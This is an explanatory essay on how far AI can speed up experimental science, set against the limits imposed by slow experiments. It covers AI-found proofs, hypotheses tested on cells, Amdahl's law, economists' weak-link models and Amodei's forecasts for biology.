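Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a more capable civilisation could have tested the theory faster, for instance by putting clocks on satellites. That test takes less than a day with rockets and atomic clocks, but nobody had either in 1915. In 1960 Robert Pound and Glen Rebka tested gravity's effect on time inside a tower at Harvard only 22.5 metres high. Their ingenuity replaced a far more expensive experiment, but their method relied on an effect in crystals that Rudolf Mössbauer had discovered in the laboratory two years earlier.

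### Ways to avoid a slow test

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. They compare this to a shopping trip, where a car ten times faster than a horse shortens the journey but not the hour spent in the shop. But they argue that a thinker can find ways around many slow tests. Each way works only under certain conditions.

| Instead of a slow test | When it works |
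|---|---|
| Reinterpret old data | The data already contain the answer |
| Find a faster test | It tracks the slow test reliably |
| Run many cheap, less reliable tests at once | Their errors are largely independent |
| Combine several experiments in one | The combined results can be separated |
| Build equipment that runs experiments faster | The process being studied is not itself slow |
| Build something that works whichever hypothesis is true | The true hypothesis is among those considered |

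Averaging many cheap tests helps less when the tests share errors, which matters a great deal in medicine. Suppose an animal test has a correlation of 0.4 with benefit to patients. Averaging ten such tests with independent errors would raise the correlation to 0.81, and averaging a hundred would raise it to 0.97. But tests on mice share some of their errors, because mice differ from people in the same ways every time. If half of the error variance is common to all the tests, the correlation can never rise above 0.53 however many tests researchers run, and they would need a different kind of test to do better.

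Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of faster equipment. It finished two years early and under budget because scientists kept improving their methods. They also imagine sending a laboratory one order for a bacterium that makes every drug of interest, instead of ordering each drug separately. The speed of the machines limited sequencing, so better machines helped enormously. But a faster laboratory would not shorten the wait for a doctor who wants to know how many patients are alive after five years, although an early measurement that reliably predicts survival might.

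GPS is their example of a design that works whether or not a theory is right. They say that engineers gave the satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not, which is not quite what happened. In 1977 the United States launched a test satellite for the system with an atomic clock and a device that could correct it for relativity. Engineers left the correction off for about 20 days and found that the clock gained 38.2 microseconds a day, compared with a predicted 38.6. Then they switched the correction on. The flexible design let them launch before settling the question, but they still needed a measurement to choose the setting.

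This method suits cases with two clear alternatives and a switch between them. It would be much harder to design a drug that works whichever of ten proteins causes a disease, because acting on all ten would probably cause more side effects.

Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast software with space probes. Programmers experiment constantly because mistakes do little harm, while space probe engineers try to get everything right before launch. So people can manage with less trial and error when failure would do serious harm. But a space probe is a favourable case, because engineers know the laws that govern its flight and can test its parts on the ground.

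### Hands-on experience

In *Contra EY*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic of Yudkowsky argues that new technology always takes a lot of trial and error. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. LED lighting took at least 30 years to become useful, and vaccines made from mRNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, took 36 years to reach mass production. The critic predicts that even a superhuman AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour in the physical world.

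These histories are weak evidence for a limit in principle. The years they cover include time inventors spent looking for money, waiting for other inventions or thinking, and an AI might shorten all of these. Estimating how long an AI would take requires knowing how many of the experiments were necessary, how long each took and which had to wait for others.

Another LessWrong writer argued that practice is useful only because it reveals how a problem works. Someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game. A reader objected that, outside mathematics and computing, people don't start out knowing the rules, and that the writer had not named one major technology developed without trial and error. The writer answered that engineers could in principle build a rocket that worked first time, after learning the necessary physics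 from small experiments that need not involve rockets. They build prototypes instead because that usually costs less.

By then both sides accepted that knowledge of the physical world has to come from measurements. They still disagreed about how many measurements a new technology needs and how closely the experiments must resemble the finished product. The answer differs from field to field. Small experiments can reveal most of what matters about a rocket because engineers can calculate the behaviour of the whole from its parts. Medical researchers usually cannot do this for the human body because of the limits of present knowledge and computing, though no one has proved that those limits are permanent.

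For some questions, the data do not exist yet. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this is true of most tasks people would like AI to do, so a program that learned far more from each example would still lack the right examples. He compares this to a twelve-hour board game for which he plans a strategy weeks ahead, but the strategy collapses within minutes because of what the other players do. Past games can reveal something about how people play, so useful predictions may still be possible. But customers who have never seen a product may not know what they would pay for it, and a company may have to offer it to them to find out.

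Existing knowledge helped Moderna design its Covid-19 vaccine quickly, but the company still had to test it on people. *Contra EY* notes that Moderna made its first batch 45 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It could move this fast because researchers had spent decades on mRNA and had already studied related viruses. The design worked without a long series of failed versions. To test it, Moderna had to give the vaccine or a placebo to about 30,000 volunteers and wait for some of them to catch the disease. By the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill, compared with 11 in the vaccine group.

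## What has AI achieved so far in mathematics and in the laboratory sciences?

In 2026, AI systems solved or made progress on several hundred open problems in mathematics. Similar systems have proposed hypotheses in biology. Laboratory tests have supported some of these, but none of the tests involved patients. In both fields, the systems use language models that propose an answer, criticise it and try again. The results differ largely because a mathematician can often find out within seconds that a proof is wrong, whereas disproving a hypothesis in biology may take months.

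Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that AI can work alone more easily where it gets fast and complete feedback on its mistakes. They compare a proof checker with the calculations and experiments that materials scientists rely on. The last two rows of the table add typical checks from medicine.

| Check | Time needed | What a pass shows |
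|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Seconds | The theorem follows from its assumptions |
| DFT calculation for a crystal | Hours | The crystal is probably stable |
| Attempt to make the crystal | Up to months | The crystal exists, if researchers read the data correctly |
| Drug test on laboratory-grown tissue | Weeks | The drug works in that tissue |
| Randomised trial | Often years | The drug helps patients like the participants |

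### Mathematics

A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. A language model writes a candidate proof in Lean's language, and if a step fails, Lean reports where. The model then rewrites that step and tries again. Nobody has to read the failed attempts, so thousands of copies of the model can work on different parts of a proof at once.

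People still have to check that the statement of the theorem means what they intended, because Lean cannot check this. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Someone who forgot to require positive numbers could get a computer-checked "disproof" at once, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

Some mathematical results can be checked without a proof checker. Suppose each computer in a network connects directly to at most three others, and a message must be able to get from any computer to any other in at most two steps. The largest such network has ten computers. For most larger limits nobody knows the answer, and mathematicians keep a table of the largest network found for each of 126 combinations of these limits. A program can check a new candidate by counting connections and steps. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific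 Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, counts 192 new records between January and early October 2026, spread over 80 of the 126 combinations. He adds that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI was responsible.

The best-known result of the year concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how water and other fluids flow. A million-dollar prize was offered for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that such a flow can reach infinite speeds if a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy AI assistance, that this can happen without an outside force,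 as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 results, and DeBardeleben reports that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs have versions that Lean can check, but the others may contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

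The model produced about one result for every eleven problems. That is a good rate when a failure uses only computing time. A laboratory that ran 4,000 different experiments to get 372 results would need a large staff and many years.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Aletheia, a system in which one program writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and another looks for flaws and sends it back for revision. The second program can miss errors that Lean would catch. In a February 2026 contest with ten unpublished research problems, Aletheia solved six, more than any other entrant. Thang Luong, who led the work, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Even a proof Lean has accepted may be too long for mathematicians to learn much from.

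### What the theorem says about water

The Navier–Stokes proofs concern equations that describe real water only approximately. The equations assume that water is continuous and, in the version the prize concerns, incompressible. Real water consists of molecules about 0.3 nanometres apart, and it compresses noticeably at speeds near that of sound, about 1,500 metres per second. As a flow in the equations approached infinite speed, it would pass the point at which either assumption fails. The proofs therefore show where the equations would stop describing water, and are not evidence that water ever moves infinitely fast.

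The mathematicians also needed only one flow that breaks down, even if nobody could produce it in a tank. An engineer who simulates a wing has little reason to worry about such a flow, because confidence in the simulation comes from wind tunnel measurements rather than a theorem.

### A hypothesis about antibiotic resistance

In 2026 *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose hypotheses in biology. One is Google's Co-Scientist, which uses several language models to suggest, criticise and rank ideas, and to revise the best. The other is Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse.

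Co-Scientist's most famous result concerns pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can help spread antibiotic resistance. They travel in particles built like a virus that infects bacteria, with a head that holds the DNA and a tail that attaches to the next bacterium. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, at Imperial College London, were studying a family of these elements that make their own heads but have no genes for tails. A tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the same elements turned up in many species. After years of experiments, the researchers found that infected bacteria release heads without tails, and that outside the cell these heads pick up loose tails from various viruses.

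The team had not yet published this answer when they put the question to Co-Scientist. Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they chose a solved problem because answers to a new one might have taken years to validate. Within two days the system returned five explanations. The one it ranked first was that the heads use tails from different viruses. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that this matched the mechanism the experiments had confirmed.

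The test was fair in that Co-Scientist, like the entrants in the protein-folding contest CASP, had to predict an answer that was not public. But CASP uses many proteins, and this test had only one question, so it is weak evidence of how often the system is right.

Much of the answer had already been published, and Co-Scientist could search the web. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which Penadés co-wrote, had reported that these elements make their own heads and take only tails from viruses. The remaining step was to recognize that one kind of head could use tails from viruses of many different bacteria.

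That step was hard for the people who knew the subject best, though it looks short in hindsight. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés explains that his laboratory had wrongly assumed for years that any particle leaving an infected cell was complete and able to infect. *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a blog post on microbial ecology, reports that the researchers gave the same background to seven other AI models, and none suggested that heads and tails might combine in this way.

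Co-Scientist supplied what Penadés calls "the final picture". It also suggested looking at the two proteins that join the head to the tail, which the experiments had found to be important. Its answer lacked the finding that the heads leave the cell without tails, an explanation of how they acquire them, and many of the other ideas in the team's paper. If the laboratory had had this hypothesis ten years earlier, it might have avoided a long detour, but it would still have needed experiments to choose among the five explanations. It is now investigating another of the five, that the elements also spread when bacteria pass DNA directly to one another. None of this work has yet produced a treatment to test on patients.

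Maria Liakata, a computer scientist quoted in Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into something new. She objected that Google had revealed few technical details and that other scientists could not easily repeat the work without Google. Google has since begun letting individual researchers use the system.

### Drugs tested on cells

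*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gary Peltz, at Stanford University, used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. The researchers had already narrowed the search by asking about epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested three proteins to block, and Peltz chose two others from the literature.

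The team tested drugs against all five proteins on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. They added a signalling molecule that causes scarring and measured how much scar tissue formed. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three proteins prevented scarring and increased the number of normal liver cells. Drugs against the third did not work and were toxic, and drugs against Peltz's two choices did not work either.

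Five proteins are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. Randomly assigning three of the five to Co-Scientist and two to Peltz would give Co-Scientist both successes 30% of the time.

The most promising drug was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a cancer. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of a "damage response" that can drive scarring. A signalling molecule had changed how DNA was packed around several hundred genes, and vorinostat reduced the number of these changes by 91%. The figure does not measure a reduction in scar tissue.

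Using these drugs was not entirely new either. Guan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which vorinostat reduced liver scarring in rodents and made the cells that cause it less active. The precedent is even clearer for the other successful target, a protein called BRD4. *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*, a 2015 paper by Ning Ding and colleagues, reported that one of the drugs Peltz's team later tested had worked in mice. Co-Scientist's contribution was to pick these two leads out of a large literature.

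Peltz's failed choices had support in the literature as well. Drugs against one of his proteins had reduced fibrosis in two kinds of mice but did nothing in the organoids. Either the mice or the organoids must be a poor guide to patients in this case, and nobody knows which. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease. The researchers also added each drug at the same time as the molecule that causes scarring, so they tested whether the drugs prevent scars, but most patients already have scars. Vorinostat can also lower the number of platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, and people with cirrhosis often have low platelet counts already. Only trials in patients can show whether the benefit outweighs such risks.

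The *Nature* paper on Co-Scientist also covers acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the system proposed, without further human input, KIRA6, a compound that interferes with how cells respond to stress. Nature Asia reports that the suggested treatments showed promise in laboratory-grown leukaemia cells but would need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

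Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which a layer of cells behind the retina stops working properly. When healthy, these cells swallow worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed finding a drug that makes them swallow more, and suggested candidates. Scientists at FutureHouse tested the candidates, Robin analysed the results, and a further round led to ripasudil, an eye drop that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. In the laboratory, cells treated with ripasudil swallowed more of these pieces.

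FutureHouse reported that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. But eye researchers were already familiar with the enzymes it blocks, and in 2015 Souska Zandi and colleagues linked them to macular degeneration in another way, through immune cells. As with the liver drugs, the AI made a new connection between things already known.

The experiment also matched conditions in a patient's eye less closely than the one Robin had proposed. A reader commenting on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* pointed out that Robin had proposed using cells taken directly from eyes, and real fragments of light-sensing cells for them to swallow. The laboratory used a standard cell line and small beads instead, because these were available and quicker. Swallowing beads is a surrogate endpoint for clearing debris, which is itself a surrogate for keeping one's sight. Finding out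 whether ripasudil slows vision loss would take a long trial in patients.

Olivier Elemento wrote in a *Nature* commentary that the two systems are a sign of a shift towards laboratory research that involves AI at every step. But people still handled the cells. Bisht and colleagues point out that people also chose the problem, provided the data and decided what would count as success, in Robin's case as in others.

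### More ideas than experiments

Google DeepMind uses Karl Popper's description of science as conjectures and refutations to explain AI's effect on research so far. AI agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but in most fields refuting one still requires an experiment, and cells grow no faster than before.

A September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT FutureTech group, which surveyed 637 scientists, offers some evidence that this has begun to affect them. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

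*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and about a third did in the physical sciences and engineering. The rest of the 44% who reported a shift must have had other late stages in mind.

Scientists use some of the time that AI saves them to check its output. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Respondents reported saving about seven hours a week, a quarter of which is an hour and three quarters, so by their own estimates most seem to save much more time than they spend checking.

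The survey probably overstates how much has changed. The researchers recruited scientists in the United States and Britain through online panels, which may attract people who use AI often, and nearly half of the respondents used it intensively. The results also depend on respondents' memories, and a backlog of untested hypotheses can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in funding. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that the researchers did not examine the quality of these hypotheses. If most of them are poor, the backlog matters little. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

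### Does cheap reasoning make measurement the scarce resource?

Nathan DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, argues that if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at everything a scientist can do on a computer, science would be limited by four things that stayed scarce: good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, well-supported conclusions, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He calls this change the "scarcity inversion". His argument isn't wrong just because the change would benefit laboratories like his own, which have rare instruments and data that nobody else can collect.

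DeBardeleben argues that AI reaches a limit wherever a task needs something that reasoning cannot supply. A model cannot use a measurement that nobody has made, and an AI cannot give itself the authority to approve a drug. He is replying to an objection he raises himself, that choosing a question and judging the evidence are also forms of reasoning, so AI should make them easier too.

This reply is convincing about measurement and authority but much weaker on selection. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year, and one in 20 of its plausible ideas is right. It will confirm about one a year, whether AI gives it a hundred ideas or ten thousand. If AI could also rank the ideas well enough that one in four of those tested was right, the laboratory would confirm five a year with the same equipment. Perfect ranking would raise this to 20, and the laboratory could then confirm more only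 by running more experiments.

AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes already replace some experiments, and a very reliable ranking of hypotheses could do the same. But no AI that ranks hypotheses about disease has a comparable record of tested predictions. In one test that DeBardeleben describes, the best automatic ranking method did better than simply asking a language model to judge the hypotheses, but it was still far from reliable.

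Models may also share errors in ranking. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four developers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that their answers tended to converge. If laboratories everywhere rely on such models, they may all test variations of one idea and miss the assumption that is wrong. DeBardeleben therefore wants facilities to reserve some time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their work.

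The same reader who noticed Robin's change of materials suggested a way to measure how good the rankings are. Each time a laboratory tests an AI's top candidates, it could also test two or three that the AI ranked lower. After enough rounds, the difference in success rates between the two groups would show whether the ranking predicts what works or only what experts find plausible. The extra candidates would add little to the cost of a test on cells.

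## How fast could AI advance the sciences that depend on experiment?

Even if AI could do all the thinking in a research project instantly, the project would still last as long as its experiments. Forecasters therefore disagree about how much AI will speed up biology and medicine mainly because they make different assumptions about how much experiments can be shortened. Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, expects biology to advance about ten times as fast as it does now. Economists who model research expect a much smaller speedup unless AI takes over at least half of the work people now do, including laboratory work.

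### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. If the improved part originally took a share p of the total time and now runs s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a research project takes ten years, and the researchers spend 40% of that time reading, planning and analysing results. If AI does this work ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 years, a speed-up of 1.56. Even if AI did it instantly, six years of experiments would remain, and the speed-up would rise only to 1.67.

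Any larger gain has to come from the experiments:

| Time the experiments take | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 3.3 |
| 1 year | 10 |
| 5 weeks | 100 |

AI could shorten the six years by making each experiment faster, running more at once, or choosing them so well that fewer are needed.

Amdahl's law applies to the length of a single project. AI could also run a hundred projects at once, which would give the field far more results each year even if each project still took six years. John Gustafson similarly observed in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. But more projects need more laboratories and volunteers, and running projects in parallel doesn't help when one discovery has to wait for another.

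### Amodei's forecast

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what might happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI". Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run.

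An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence, namely how much a task would benefit from more of it. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence, and lists five things that can limit it:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace |
| Missing data | Particle physicists lack the measurements to choose between their theories |
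| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Human constraints | The law requires clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

He expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, AI might invent a test on cells that replaces one on animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. He guesses that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

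Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are consistent if each line of research takes at least a few years but almost any number of lines can run at once. The second view therefore depends on researchers being able to make most discoveries without waiting for other discoveries.

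### Could CRISPR have come earlier?

According to Amodei, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many began as low-budget side projects, most did not depend on one another, and some could have been made years earlier.

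Amodei's example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which bacteria use as an immune system. He writes that scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The history supports this only in part. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues found odd repeated DNA in *E. coli* whose function they did not know. Reports that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA came only in 2005, from three groups. Two years later a team at the food company Danisco showed that bacteria became resistant to a virus when they acquired a matching stretch. In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier's group described a second RNA molecule that the cutting enzyme needs, and by mid-2012 Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues had made the enzyme cut DNA at sites they chose.

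So for most of those 25 years nobody knew enough to infer that CRISPR could edit genes, and once the last fact was known, the inference took little more than a year. Better reasoning could still have helped. Francisco Mojica had found the repeats in very different microbes in the 1990s, but few others took an interest, and several journals rejected his paper on the match with viruses. An AI that searched every new sequence might have found that match sooner, but it would then have needed much the same experiments as people did between 2007 and 2012, several of which built on earlier ones.

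*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found, mostly on their own, a system that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic's experts do not know what the system does, and finding out will take laboratory work.

Amodei's other reasons have gaps too. The same researchers may succeed repeatedly because early success brings them money and equipment. People remember the cheap side projects that worked, so nobody knows how many failed for each success.

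New tools also take years to help patients. Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment, for two inherited blood diseases, in November 2023, eleven years after the key experiment. Suppose tools account for half of all progress, AI invents them ten times as often, and everything else continues at the old pace. Progress would then be 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), and only after people had learned to use the tools. Amodei's tenfold gain therefore requires AI to speed up the rest of biology as well.

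### Weak links

Economists call a necessary task that holds back all the others a weak link. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of such tasks and replies directly to Amodei. In the main version, the overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of the tasks. For two equally important tasks with speeds a and b, this is

2 / (1/a + 1/b)

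If both speeds start at 1 and one becomes infinite, their harmonic mean rises only to 2. Amdahl's law uses the same kind of average. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the typical field came close to this pattern. But that study compared teams of people, and machines may combine with people differently.

Non-labour costs, such as equipment and materials, make up about a third of research spending. If everything this money buys became infinitely productive, research in this model would go 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law would give 1.5, but the model squares that figure because the laboratory also spends the third of its budget it saves on the remaining tasks, making them 1.5 times as fast. If AI can do only half of this non-labour work, and microscopes, buildings and chemicals account for the rest, the limit is 1.44. Even these figures may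 be too high for medicine, because hiring more technicians doesn't make cells grow or patients recover sooner.

AI would have a much larger effect if it also took over tasks that people do now. If it were infinitely good at them, the greatest possible speed-up would be

2.25 / (share of human tasks left to people)²

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
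| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 36 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of these tasks. Jones concludes that even millions of artificial geniuses would not achieve this speed-up if more than half of the tasks could not be done on a computer. Amodei can answer that the AI he describes would also run robots. Much of the disagreement is then about how much laboratory work robots can do.

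Benjamin Jones points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take a person a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. This is good evidence that speeding up one task achieves little, but much weaker evidence about a machine that could do most of the tasks. Benjamin Jones's formula allows for enormous gains in that case.

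Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, use a different model, in which scientific productivity is a product:

questions × ideas × experimental designs × testing

In the product model, a tenfold improvement in any one factor multiplies the total by ten. This model fits better if AI chooses better hypotheses, because the same experiments then yield more discoveries. If AI only speeds up the thinking, experiments still take just as long and Amdahl's law applies.

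In September 2026, AI was still poor at choosing experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to use it. The test counts the laboratory's own decision as correct, so an agent with a better idea would lose marks.

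In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) considers an AI that is faster, more knowledgeable and more reliable than today's but has roughly the same mix of abilities. TsviBT separates tasks that such an AI might speed up ten or a hundred times from those it would speed up only a bit, such as designing novel experiments and reaching a conceptual understanding. If the second group took up a fifth of researchers' thinking time and AI did not help with it at all, researchers could think at most five times as fast. By contrast, *Riffing on Machines of Loving Grace* starts from Amodei's more powerful AI and predicts superhuman planning of experiments.

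### Who thinks Amodei is wrong?

Some people think Amodei expects too little. The powerful AI he describes resembles a very large number of very fast human geniuses, and a machine could become far more capable than that within ten years. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a much smarter mind could find ways around most slow tests, the delays Amodei considers unavoidable may be shorter than he thinks. Neither he nor they can measure how many experiments such a mind would need.

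A similar dispute concerns growth in the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than they assume, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously each group takes weak links.

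Others think AI could even make science worse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, describe a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists publish more and more papers without a matching increase in progress. The problem is older than today's AI, because universities reward people for the number of papers they publish. But AI makes papers easier to write, and researchers who use it without enough expertise add errors. This is a serious worry for academic science, but less so for a company that needs a working drug, because a trial will show if the drug does not work.

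Blekhman, a computational biologist, compares the present forecasts to earlier hopes for computers. American businesses had bought many computers by the 1980s, but economists could find little effect on productivity. Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, so the comparison suggests a delay more than a permanent disappointment. Blekhman also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said that AlphaFold did "a billion years of PhD time" in one year. That figure roughly equals one five-year PhD for each of 200 million protein shapes. Biology as a whole did not advance nearly that much, because finding a protein's shape is only one of the tasks that lead to a treatment.

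### Automated laboratories

Materials science is one of the easier fields to automate. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory whose early claims about new materials needed correction. Its robots make materials and, for battery research, measure how easily ions move through them. The laboratory now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

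The robots can't always recover when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. When they can't, a graduate student gets an alert, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from home. People still set the direction of the research.

Speeding up both the thinking and the experiments shortens a project far more than speeding up either alone. In the ten-year project, robots that made the experiments 100 times faster would still leave four years of human thinking, so the whole project would go about 2.5 times faster. If AI also did the thinking ten times faster, the project would take under six months, making it about 22 times faster than the original.

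Biology is harder to automate, partly because cells take time to grow. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty notes that nearly every experiment in molecular biology starts with copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. *E. coli* bacteria divide about every 20 minutes at best, and human cells about once a day. Growing a million cells from one takes about 20 rounds of division, or about seven hours for the bacteria and 20 days for the human cells.

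A robot cannot make human cells divide faster, but some biological delays may last only until someone finds a different method. For example, the salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* divides every 9.4 minutes and could replace the slower-growing *E. coli* in some work. A way to copy DNA without living cells would be better still.

Biological experiments also fail for reasons that a robot isn't programmed to look for. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse and whose laboratory spent six months finding out why one project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to detect an unexpected oily film in the dish.

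Cost is another limit. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost about $300. An AI could quickly design 10,000 such proteins, but the DNA to test them would cost about $3 million. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* attributes the high prices partly to a business that relies on large profit margins and strong patents, so the limit is not entirely biological.

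### Better instruments and human tissue

A better instrument can reduce the number of experiments a biologist needs. *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (Plesa, 2026) gives the example of a white blood cell chasing bacteria. The cell constantly changes course, but the best way to study its state is to kill it and measure about 20,000 things once. According to Plesa, every existing tool sacrifices speed, breadth or the life of the cell. Biologists therefore have to piece together how a cell behaves from many dead ones. An instrument without this trade-off could observe the same cell before and after a drug reaches it. AI might help design one, but engineers would still have to build it and check that it does not disturb the cell.

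Human tissue grown in the laboratory could replace some slower animal tests. In 2022 Lorna Ewart and colleagues, mostly from the company Emulate, tested 27 drugs on small chips that contained several kinds of human liver cells with fluid flowing past them. The chips identified 87% of those known to damage people's livers, including some that had seemed safe in animals. They gave no false alarms, but very few of the 27 drugs were safe, so this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

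Researchers can quickly validate organ chips that predict harm, because companies already know which past drugs harmed patients. Chips that predict benefit would be more valuable, since lack of benefit is the main reason drugs fail, but they are harder to make. A month-old chip will not have developed a disease that takes 30 years to appear, and a liver chip cannot show what a drug does to the brain.

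### Faster trials

Some delays in medical research come from the body and others from the way people organise trials.

| Delay | Main cause | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells and animals | Biological | Other organisms, or methods that need none |
| Waiting for patients to recover, fall ill or die | Biological | A reliable surrogate endpoint, or a much more effective drug |
| Finding volunteers and signing contracts with hospitals | Mostly institutional | Permanent networks of hospitals |
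| Review by ethics committees and regulators | Institutional | A single review, or one that starts before the trial ends |
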